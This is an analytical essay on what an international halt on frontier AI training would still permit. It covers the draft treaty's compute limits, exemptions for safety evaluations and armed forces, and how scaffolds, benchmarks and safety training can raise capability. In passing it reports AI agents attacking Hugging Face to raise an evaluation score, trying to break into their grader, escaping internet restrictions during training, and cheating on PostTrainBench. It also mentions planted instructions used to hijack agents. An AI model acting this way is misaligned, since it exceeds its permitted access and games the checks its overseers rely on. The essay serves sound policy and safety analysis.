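Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed attempt to set out what a halt would permit and whom it would exempt, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI much smarter than humans at every mental task could cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition with a technical body to administer the rules, and either country could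 veto that body's decisions. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, so its clauses are evidence of what careful advocates would permit, not of what states would accept.

### Three limits on training

The draft sets its limits in floating-point operations (FLOP). The table shows how long the H100, a widely used AI chip, would take to reach them. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The times in the middle row are derived from the other two rows.

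| Limit | What happens above it | Time on 16 chips | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Training needs approval and monitoring | About a week | Under 2 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | Further training of an existing model is banned | About 10 weeks | About 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | All training is banned | 2 years | Under 3 hours |

The draft's highest limit on training computation is a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best in August 2025, took about three times as much computation to train as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better methods keep producing stronger models from the same computation.

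By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above this limit. Many are free to download, so governments could not realistically stop people from using them. The limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training is meant to stop anyone from changing these models very much. The draft counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training.

To train a model between the lowest and highest limits, a developer would have to submit all the code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could examine the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities or behaviour looked worrying.

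Developers would need no permission below 10²² FLOP. The draft does not specify whether several runs on the same model count together, so a developer might try to split a large amount of post-training into small runs. A final agreement would need a rule for this.

### Exceptions for safety evaluations

The limits apply regardless of a developer's purpose. Under the draft, governments would assume that anyone who exceeded them without permission was trying to build superintelligence. Purpose does matter for exceptions, which the technical body may grant for activities "such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology", along with anything else its director-general considers safe. An exception could permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or make approval the normal outcome for a smaller one.

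Scher and colleagues do not define a safety evaluation or explain why one would need so much training. Evaluators usually measure a model that already exists, but they might want to train it further to learn what a hostile user could turn it into, or build a dangerous model to study. Either could produce the kind of system the agreement is supposed to prevent. The test ban's negotiators rejected exceptions for safety tests and peaceful explosions for much the same reason.

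The exception also refers only to the main training limit, not the lower one for post-training. Developers do much of their safety training during post-training, so it is unclear whether the most obvious kind of safety work could qualify.

Either the United States or China could veto an exception, which would make it hard for the other to pass off a weapons project as safety work. But they could also trade approvals, each accepting the other's doubtful projects, much as the nuclear powers bargained in private over which experiments to keep legal.

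*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is another version of the same text, with almost the same exception but different voting rules. Its 15-member council approves exceptions by a two-thirds majority, so if all 15 voted, ten votes would be enough, and neither Washington nor Beijing could block an exception alone. This version is also more lenient about training between the lowest and highest limits. If the international agency does not reply within 30 days or ask for more time, the developer may go ahead.

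### Using the models that already exist

Both versions would let people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues define the methods used to create frontier models (the most capable ones) to exclude techniques that do not change a model's parameters, "such as prompting". By the same reasoning, a company or an army could build new scaffolds around an old model.

Scher and colleagues recognise that someone might discover a way of prompting an old model that makes it perform much better on an important test, and they want the technical body to watch for this. The body could then recommend lower training limits, but those would not affect a model that already existed, so it would have to restrict how people used their chips. The draft allows this, but Scher and colleagues expect such use to be harder to monitor than training.

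They judged in August 2025 that existing systems did not seem capable enough to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. They also wrote that if a model could do much of the work of developing AI, governments would have to control its use as well as its training.

That judgement soon came into question. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that Claude was responsible for more than 80% of the code added to its software. Its engineers were adding eight times as much code a day as two years earlier, and the typical employee in a survey of 130 estimated that AI had roughly quadrupled their output.

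These figures come from a company that sells the product, and neither code volume nor employees' estimates measure research progress directly. But the figures cast doubt on the assumption that made it seem safe to leave existing models running. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, a halt that began now might need to limit what developers use their models for.

### Why the draft restricts research

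Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a limit on computation "will not pause AI development", even if it is lower than the amount developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models.

Scher and colleagues reach the same conclusion from past trends. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve after five years what would have taken 243 times as much computation at the start. A single invention can also match years of gradual progress. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, may have cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

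Their draft therefore restricts research that could:

- significantly improve the training of general-purpose AI;
- let developers train models outside monitored facilities;
- produce better AI chips or better ways to manufacture them.

It encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. Military applications appear in neither list. An army could argue that a system for recognising tanks is a narrow application, and the technical body would have to decide whether the army was right.

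Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until safety researchers have learned how to control much more powerful systems, yet their list of encouraged research does not mention this work. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful, so officials would have to judge many safety projects individually. Their draft provides for auditors inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research.

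The test ban imposes nothing like this on the weapons laboratories. Scher and colleagues cite a different precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. They estimate the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work.

Research is much harder to monitor than a large data centre. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice big secret projects, but concede a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach undetected. Governments would also need to restrict what scientists teach and publish, which would be controversial in any country with strong protections for speech. If they refused, the remaining limit on computation would become less effective every year.

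### Keeping the means to restart

President Clinton accepted the test ban on condition that the United States kept the ability to resume testing. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, states could resume large-scale AI training much more quickly, because their chips would stay in monitored data centres and continue to run permitted models. A centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the main training limit in under three hours, though training a model as strong as the best existing ones would take longer.

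Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because existing AI systems are useful and because they think inspectors could monitor the chips.

The draft agreement has other provisions meant to discourage withdrawal. A state may leave if extraordinary events threaten its "supreme interests", but it must give a year's notice and, before it goes, hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The United States, by contrast, could leave the test ban with its laboratories and test site intact. A great power might refuse to surrender its data centres. The draft would then allow other members to impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack the equipment.

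Finke recommends a notice period of only four months, in case a state outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up with the members. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months, so a longer wait could let the outsider overtake them. The longer period in the draft gives members more time to deal with a member that gives notice, but protects them less against states that never joined.

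Developers could also use permitted work to prepare for the end of a halt. Finke points out that if they know when an agreement will expire, they can use the remaining time to get ready for a burst of development. If the agreement ends when AI has become safe enough, companies with money at stake will work hard to satisfy the official test, whether or not the danger has passed. He proposes a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. That organisation would need experts, and many of the best qualified would have worked for the companies waiting to restart.

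### Proposals to slow down without stopping

People inside the AI companies have mostly asked for something weaker than a halt. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, compared the progress he feared to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

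Amodei's September essay took up the statement's theme but made clear that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. His plan has three parts:

- evaluators who work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's;
- common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress in democratic countries;
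- an attempt to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, if members can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for its competitors. By November it had begun working with such evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In that essay he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposed a law with speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over the whole process of improving AI.

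This approach permits large training runs, and outside evaluators check how a company carries them out. The evaluators could examine the training process as well as the finished model, so they might notice a safety project that was really a way to increase capability, which an inspector who only counts computing operations would miss.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in a plan that lets it continue training, but it also has a serious argument against stopping alone. In June 2026, Quartz reported, the company said that a pause by one developer would only change who was ahead. It said a credible slowdown would require several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify one another's compliance. Scher and colleagues also consider acting alone a weak option, estimating that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

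### What developers stopped in 2026

The pauses so far have followed security failures, and the companies decided their scope themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training.

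OpenAI gave more details in August. For two weeks, it had suspended reinforcement learning intended for models it planned to release. This is a form of post-training in which a model learns by trial and error. The company restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent had evaded internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would also pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use lets the model take actions such as searching the web or executing programs. The company said it would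 resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

Read literally, this wording allowed OpenAI to train and run its less capable models, and to let its best models answer questions as long as they had no tools. Customers could therefore keep using many of its products while the most dangerous research was on hold.

Anthropic's pause was narrower. The company halted cybersecurity evaluations that involved outside systems and, for several weeks, stopped reinforcement learning in the settings it considered riskiest. The announced pause did not cover other training, and the company later resumed most of the work it had stopped.

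These pauses covered some of the activities that a halt on training would permit. Scher and colleagues treat safety evaluations as a candidate for special permission, but the Hugging Face attack began during an evaluation. Amodei wrote that the agents had also tried to break into the system that was grading them. Leicht's *Locked Down*, an opinion essay on government control of AI, mentions attacks that Anthropic's models launched from inside the testing environments of Britain's AI Security Institute. To test whether a model can attack a network, an evaluator has to give it tools and a target, and a mistake in the surrounding software can turn the test into a real attack.

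The companies were responding to the immediate danger that an agent would escape, whereas a treaty would mainly aim to stop models from becoming more capable. A halt may need separate rules for the two problems. It could let evaluators test a model only on computers without internet access, much as a weapons laboratory may compress plutonium only if the experiment stays subcritical.

Voluntary pauses also depend on trust. A company can decide for itself how to define its "most capable models" and when its safeguards are good enough. Embedded evaluators could make the company's claims easier to check, but they would need the freedom to report violations publicly.

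### Armed forces under the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues do not exempt armed forces from the training limits. Each government would promise not to exceed the limits or let anyone in its jurisdiction exceed them, including its defence ministry and intelligence agencies.

Scher and colleagues would, however, let inspectors treat sensitive sites differently. A military data centre might have more automatic monitoring, fewer visits by foreign inspectors and stricter security during those visits. They acknowledge that armed forces may want no monitoring at all, and hope this compromise will make the agreement easier to accept, but warn that other members may think it unfair.

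The compromise depends on technology that is not ready. Scher and colleagues doubt that remote monitoring with current chips could withstand a determined government, and estimate that secure mechanisms would take another two to five years to develop. Until then, the sites with the strongest reason to hide something would admit the fewest inspectors. The draft's remedy is to require operators to switch off any AI hardware that inspectors cannot verify. Applied strictly, this rule would force a defence ministry to either open its data centre to inspectors or stop using it.

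Hidden military sites would be a bigger problem. A member could ask for a short-notice inspection, but the coalition's council would have to approve it unanimously. Since the United States and China would be its first members, each could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on spies, satellites and informants, as governments do now when they suspect a secret nuclear test.

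The draft also does not stop armed forces from using their existing models. Its limits would apply to training a new model for planning air strikes, but not to using an existing one. In a separate outline of steps that might lead to the agreement, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China first promise to avoid certain uses of AI, including being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

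### How existing AI laws treat armed forces

Lawmakers have so far gone much further in exempting military AI. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so it applies to private contractors as well as armies. It also covers systems that are not on the European market but whose output is used in the Union exclusively for those purposes.

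The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells the same system to hospitals and to a defence ministry, it must still comply with the Act. A system built for soldiers also comes under the Act if the police later use it for law enforcement. The main legal reason for the exemption is that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states.

The Act also exempts systems and models that developers create and use solely for scientific research. It generally does not cover research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, although it does cover tests in real-world conditions. Even a civilian laboratory could therefore do a great deal of work outside the Act if it never intended to sell its model.

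The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024. Under Article 3, matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention". Governments may also choose not to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that they still respect international law and their democratic institutions. The article also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

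Neither law was written to halt AI development, so these exclusions do not show that governments would insist on the same terms in a halt. But a defence ministry that wanted an exemption could propose the same wording. If negotiators adopted it, a government could continue a large training run by moving it from a company to a military laboratory and using the result only for defence. Scher and colleagues' draft would prohibit the run in either place.

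### Frontier models in defence ministries and weapons laboratories

Armed forces could start from the advanced models that commercial developers have already supplied to them. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop AI for national security work.

In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from all three nuclear stewardship laboratories. OpenAI said the work would include reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials, and that its researchers with security clearances would review how the model was used. Later that year Livermore made Claude available to about 10,000 staff.

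These announcements reveal little about classified work and do not show that anyone has used a language model to design a warhead. Contracts between governments and AI companies can also change quickly. But civil and military AI are harder to separate when the laboratories use models that companies developed largely for ordinary customers. Under the draft agreement, the laboratories could keep using their copies and write new software around them.

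Governments may also take more direct control of the strongest models. Leicht thinks this is inevitable, because states have repeatedly absorbed technologies that threatened their monopoly on force. He describes American officials considering whether to restrict freely available models, limit access to trusted partners and give intelligence agencies more influence over AI policy. He supports some of these measures, but fears they will concentrate power in the intelligence agencies or in political appointees.

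His prediction is speculative, but it matters for the timing of a halt. If governments agreed to one while private companies still did most of the training, inspectors would mainly visit commercial data centres. If the most capable systems had already moved into classified programmes, the same agreement would require foreign inspectors to enter some of each country's most secret buildings, and the pressure for a military exemption would be much stronger.

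## How evaluation and safety work can raise AI capability

A halt would probably permit testing AI models and making them safer, but this work could still raise their capability. Evaluators may find better ways to run a model, and the graded tasks they write can become training material. Safety training can make a model more useful, and AI agents that do safety research can also be used for other research. Better training methods can also let a small run achieve what used to require a large one. Almost all the evidence comes from civilian benchmarks, so any conclusion about military capability is an inference.

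### The same model in a better scaffold

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other, both published on the same day.

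The harnesses differed mainly in memory. In the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When the record grew too long, the software condensed it, a step called compaction.

The two headline scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is fairer to compare the harnesses at the same setting:

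| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model did better at the lowest effort setting with its memory intact than at the highest setting without it. The cost at maximum effort also fell from about $26,000 to $17,000, and on games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter. An owner could use savings like these to run more copies of a model on the same chips.

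OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game repeatedly. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results with Astra support its explanation.

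Some news reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those figures come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, a difference of 55 points. The better harness added another 36 points to Astra's score at the same reasoning effort. On this test, improving the harness, which a halt would permit, raised the score substantially, but by less than the new model did.

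Other comparisons show that scaffolds matter more for some models than for others. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents ten hours on one chip to post-train small models for particular tests. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in an open-source one. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same in Anthropic's scaffold (17.1%) and the open-source one (17.3%).

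Several years earlier, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) had measured the potential of such methods in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They rated each technique by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase the original training computation to get the same improvement. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, though answers took about ten times as much computation to produce. Teaching a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine gave a gain of more than 20 on some tests and took about 0.1% of the original training computation.

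Davidson and his co-authors took these figures from other people's experiments and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. Developers have since built many of the techniques into their products, so no one could gain from those again during a halt, but new techniques may follow. When ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness that let the model write and run programs, it built its own route finders and planning tools for each game. If models can improve their own scaffolds, this kind of progress will need less human work.

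### From tests to training material

An evaluation usually consists of tasks and a way to grade the answers automatically. Reinforcement learning needs the same two things, because it strengthens whatever behavior led to a high score. If a government laboratory writes a thousand graded exercises to find out whether a model can break into computer networks, the laboratory could also use them to train the model to do it.

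PostTrainBench shows how quickly a test can become a target. Rank and colleagues introduced it in March 2026 to track how well AI can do AI research and to study the risks. By November, other researchers had built several systems to raise scores on it. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) went further by describing a way to generate many post-training tasks. Agents attempt the tasks, and developers can then train a model on the records of those attempts. This builds the skill into the model, whereas earlier systems had mostly improved the scaffold around it.

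Scores on PostTrainBench rose over the same months. In March, the best agent raised the average score of four small models from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1%, so the agent closed about 36% of the gap. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had raised one of the four models from 4.5% to 36.5%. The developer's version scored 44.8%, so this agent closed about 79% of the gap. The two results are not strictly comparable, but stronger agents probably explain most of the improvement. The older GPT-5.5 reached only 27.5% in the same scaffold.

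The agents did best on narrow skills with clear scores. One trained a small Google model to 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly. Google's own version scored 67%, but Google had trained it for a much wider range of uses. A defence ministry may want this sort of narrow improvement, and inspectors would find it hard to notice. Ten hours on one chip uses less than half a percent of the 10²² FLOP at which Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would start to require approval.

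Some of the gains that agents report are false. Rank and colleagues found agents training on the test questions and submitting models that someone else had trained. Anyone who used such scores to enforce a halt would need to check how the agents got them.

Makers of safety benchmarks often want developers to train for a better score. In the interview study *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), they named "hill-climbing", or repeatedly adjusting a model to raise its score, as one of the intended uses. This is harmless if the benchmark measures something like honesty, but dangerous if it measures skill at attacking networks. Evaluators can keep such tasks secret from AI companies, but a military laboratory that writes its own tasks can always train on them.

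### Safety training that makes a model more useful

The best-known example of safety training that also made a model more useful is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Developers trained it on examples of people following instructions, then rewarded it for answers that people preferred. This extra training used about 0.3% of the computation used in the original training. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would have taken more than 3,900 times as much ordinary training to get the same improvement in following instructions. The model became much easier to use, but it did not become more capable across the board, since the extra training brought no gain on many other language tests.

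Such cases make it hard to tell safety projects from capability projects. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to separate them by measurement. They combined each model's results on a dozen capability tests into a single score and checked whether models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on safety. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 79% for a test of how well a model satisfies users.

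On other tests, however, more capable models scored as less safe. They were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, with a correlation of −67% between capability and safety. On a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons, where knowing less counts as safer, the correlation was −88%.

These figures compare different models, so they do not show how safety training affects any one of them. A larger model may repeat fewer misconceptions because it has learned more facts, even if nobody has tried to make it safer. The study does show that a developer could report a rise in capability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

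Later research suggests that no single benchmark can settle the question. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' behaviour and decides which are unsafe. Models' R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on a general knowledge test when recognising safe and unsafe behaviour counted equally, but only 0.16 when just recognising safe behaviour counted. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the official score. The researchers also found a strong trade-off between two of the benchmarks in their first seven models, but it disappeared once they had tested 18.

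*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, found that training aimed at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than one would expect from their growth in general capability. But such training could also have military value, because commanders could trust a more reliable agent with harder work.

### Safety research by AI agents

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did safety research by trying to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, freely available models. The behaviours included deception, flattery, and obeying instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document.

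Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and the agent then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see the scores and build on one another's methods. They continued for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped rising.

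The score measured how much the method closed the gap between the original model's performance and a perfect result. It was averaged across three to five benchmarks in a way that penalized neglecting any of them. The researchers rejected a method if it made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

The agents improved the models on all ten problems. They closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), but only 26% for flattery. The improvements also appeared on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

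The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

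In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, this training had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The winning method used only about 2,400 training examples. If safety training can require so little training, developers have less reason to ask for exceptions for very large training runs.

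The researchers tested the small models for losses in capability, not gains, and in only three areas, so the experiment does not show that safety training made the models more capable. Claude also did not become a better researcher by taking part, since nobody changed its parameters.

The equipment for the experiment would be easier to reuse. An organisation could keep the same agents, shared record of results and automatic scoring, but replace the safety benchmarks with tests of another skill. PostTrainBench already sets agents almost the same task, and Chen and colleagues have published their code. A developer could also train a future model on records of the agents' work, which is the approach RSI-Dojo takes to post-training. Neither approach has been tested directly with safety research as the starting point, but both need only existing methods.

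An earlier Anthropic project was even more closely linked to capability. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as research on supervising AI systems that are smarter than people. Agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, and Anthropic says they outperformed human researchers. A good solution would help people control powerful models, but it would also help developers train strong models in fields where reliable answers are scarce, possibly including military planning.

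A limit on training would hardly affect this sort of research. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods. Half an hour of training for each, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, totals roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a third of the draft agreement's lowest limit. Running the agents also takes a good deal of computing power, but that does not count as training.

### More from a capped training run

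Safety researchers also have reason to make training more efficient, since runs that use less compute let them try more ideas. Under a halt, these improvements would raise the capability of the models that developers could still train.

Suppose a defence ministry is allowed to train models with up to 10²⁴ FLOP, the main limit in the draft agreement. It wants to match a model trained before the halt with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times its limit. If better methods make each operation *r* times as effective every year, the ministry will catch up after *t* years, where *r*ᵗ = 500, so *t* = ln 500 ÷ ln *r*.

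| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the capped run catches up |
|---|---|
| None | Never |
| 1.5 times | About 15 |
| 3 times | 5.7 |
| 6 times | 3.5 |
| 9 times | 2.8 |
| 40 times | 1.7 |

Scher and colleagues used the threefold rate. The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from many tests on a common scale. It treats a model's capability as *k* × ln(training computation) + *b*, where *b* stands for the quality of the methods. Its central estimate is that *b* rises by about 0.3 units a year, which has the same effect as using six times as much computation.

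That estimate is very uncertain, as the same study puts the yearly rise between 0.1 and 0.5 units. If *k* stays at its central value, a 500-fold difference in computation corresponds to about one unit, so catching up could take between two and ten years. Among models with the best methods of their time, the central estimate is a ninefold gain each year, with a range of 3-fold to 40-fold.

More fundamentally, these rates come from years when training runs were also growing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, re-examined an estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times. Most of the rest seems to have come from methods that help more as training runs get larger. For example, the transformer's advantage over an older design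 grew from about 8 times to 29 times within the range they tested.

If that is right, past efficiency gains depended partly on ever larger runs, and a fixed limit would slow further gains. A 100-fold gain over 11 years is about 1.5 times a year, the rate used for the 15-year figure in the table. The ministry would probably make faster progress than this. The largest transformers in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, while a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could train a model thousands of times as large, which would benefit from methods that barely help small models.

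The ministry could learn better methods from civilian research, unless the halt restricted that research too, as Scher and colleagues propose. If all civilian research stopped, the capped run would never catch up.

Many governments would not need to catch up this way because they could download a model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about five times the draft's compute limit to train. Better training methods would matter most to a state that had no access to strong models or wanted to train a new one from scratch on its own secret data.

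### Revealing an ability or adding one

A model's score can rise without the model having learned anything. Astra's parameters were the same in both of ARC Prize's harnesses. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and runs them that way in its own products. On this view, the Standard harness hid an ability Astra already had. ARC Prize defends that harness on the grounds that it tests every company's model under the same conditions, and that a truly general intelligence should be able to cope with them.

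PostTrainBench offers a way to estimate how much of a gain from training is new ability. Rank and colleagues also tested the small models without training them, after showing them a few solved examples in the prompt. The examples alone raised the average score from 7.5% to 18.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from the best agent's ten hours of training, which raised it to 23.2%. Many of the untrained models had failed because they did not give their answers in the required format. But examples barely helped with calling software functions, while the best agent's training raised that score from 1.5% to 75.9%. In that case, training seems to have added a skill, or at least brought out one that simple prompting could not.

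For a government judging a halt, it matters who already knew about the hidden ability. An armed force that already runs its models with the best available settings gains nothing when an evaluator discovers them, but a force with poor software could gain a great deal. Tools can also give a system new abilities without any change to the model, as when an agent gains access to a database or a drone.

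Gains from working on an old model may also run out. Once Astra had its memory, its ARC-AGI-3 score was close to 100% at every level of effort, so the test could not measure further improvement. Chen and colleagues' agents tried 221 methods against flattery and closed only about a quarter of the gap. Davidson and colleagues expected people to keep finding and combining cheap improvements, but did not know how large the total gain could be. Nobody has measured how far a strong model can improve over several years with its parameters fixed.

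Some safety work should leave capability unchanged or even reduce it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests limits what users can do with it, and removing its knowledge of biological weapons takes away an ability. A monitor that reports suspicious behaviour need not change the model. A halt could permit such work with little risk, although an armed force might not want a model that refuses its orders.

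### Which military tasks would gain most

None of these studies tested a military task, so any ranking depends on how closely military work resembles the tasks they did test. It seems especially helpful if a computer can score a task's result and if the task can be practised many times at low cost.

Cyber operations have the strongest case for a large gain from permitted work, because a program can check whether an agent has broken into a test network, and the agent can try again a thousand times. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents with tools can carry such skills out of a test and into real systems. The programmer Simon Willison lists OpenAI's own scores on ExploitGym, a test of attacking software, as 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because those scores compare two different models, they show that cyber skills were still rising with new training, but not how much permitted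 work could add to an old model.

Intelligence analysis would probably benefit too, because much of it is searching documents and combining facts. Davidson and colleagues found that teaching a model to use a web browser improved its results on a question-answering test as much as increasing its training more than 13-fold would have. Safety work to reduce false claims would also help analysts, and Chen and colleagues' agents closed 40% of that gap in one small model. But an analyst's most important judgments are often about what a rival intends. The correct answer may not be known for years, if ever, so it is difficult to grade a model on such questions or train it to answer them better.

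The evidence on planning is harder to interpret. ARC-AGI-3 requires players to explore, set goals and plan, and Astra needed fewer moves than a typical human player on 96% of the levels. Astra's improvement with better memory suggests that scaffolds could help with long plans for moving supplies or aircraft. But the games have fixed rules and no opponent, while in war an enemy would try to make the plan fail. Armed forces could practise against simulated enemies, but their models might then learn to exploit mistakes in the simulation.

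For autonomous weapons and vehicles, safety work may matter more than new abilities. An enemy could try to hijack an agent by planting false instructions in the data it receives. Chen and colleagues' agents closed 79% of the gap on a similar weakness, though in a small text-only model. If such methods also worked on a drone, commanders might let it operate with less supervision. They would first need to test it with real sensors and in bad weather, and an AI halt would not prevent those tests.

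## Where the nuclear comparison holds and fails

During an AI halt, engineers could test each change to a drone's software on a real drone. Warhead designers have been unable to do the equivalent since the 1990s, because the test ban forbids the explosion that would show whether a complete weapon works. The nuclear record is therefore only a partial guide to an AI halt.

### The argument and its premises

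The comparison rests on four premises:

1. Work that the test ban permitted made nuclear forces more effective.
2. It did so by a few recognisable routes.
3. An AI halt that permitted evaluation and safety work would leave similar routes open.
4. Nothing else would close them.

If all four are true, military AI would keep improving during such a halt. Writers who compare nuclear arms control with AI have mostly asked instead whether rivals could check each other's compliance.

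There is strong evidence that nuclear forces became more effective, but one of the clearest gains came from putting a new fuze on an old submarine warhead, which was ordinary engineering that the test ban never restricted. The stewardship programme's simulations and plutonium experiments mainly gave the laboratories confidence in old warheads and some freedom to alter them.

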